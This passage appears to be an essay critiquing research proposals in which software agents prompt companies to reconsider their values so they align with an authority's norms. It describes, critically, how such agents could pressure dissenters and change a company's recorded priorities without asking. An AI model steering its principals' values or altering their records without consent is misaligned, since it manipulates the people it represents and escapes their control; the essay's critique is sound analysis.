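Prompting people to reconsider their values can change those values directly, whereas changing a fine can affect them only indirectly. This makes some of the language in the equilibrium paper uncomfortable. Ajmeri and colleagues write of "influencing the values" of a system's members, and suggest that organisations include measures of misalignment in what they optimise. Suppose 30 of 100 delivery companies object to the minimum gap. The authority can reduce that number by changing the norm, which may take a year of hearings, or by having each company's agent ask it to reconsider, which takes almost no effort. A program that minimises misalignment would choose the easier option, even if the companies were right to object.

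The choice of whom to prompt adds to the problem. The proposed trigger is a repeated failure to find a way of acting that satisfies both a member's values and the norms. Companies that already agree with the norm would rarely set off this trigger, so most prompts would go to those that object. Even a neutrally worded question puts pressure on people if only dissenters have to answer it.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using their groupings to design marketing or electoral campaigns aimed at people with particular preferences. Groupings like these could make the pressure more precise. The information that keeps a minority's views visible would also help somebody trying to change them.

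There is still a good case for reflection. People often discover what they value only when they have to act on it, and a company that has never considered the risk to pedestrians may be glad to be asked about it. Avoiding prompts would not leave values untouched either, since norms shape what people value anyway. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise the danger. They want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, to leave a record that others can audit, and to involve the agent's principal "when necessary". That last condition is too weak, because an agent that changes its record of a company's priorities without asking has not helped the company to reflect, and may no longer represent it. The company should have to confirm every such change.

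The authority should also not count a change in a company's values as a success in itself, because that gives it a reason to persuade companies when it should listen to them. It could test whether its prompts steer companies by sending them to a random half, including both supporters and objectors, and comparing their later views with those of the rest. If the prompts only helped companies to think, some supporters would probably turn against the norm. If nearly every change favoured the authority, it would have reason to suspect the prompts and review the norm.
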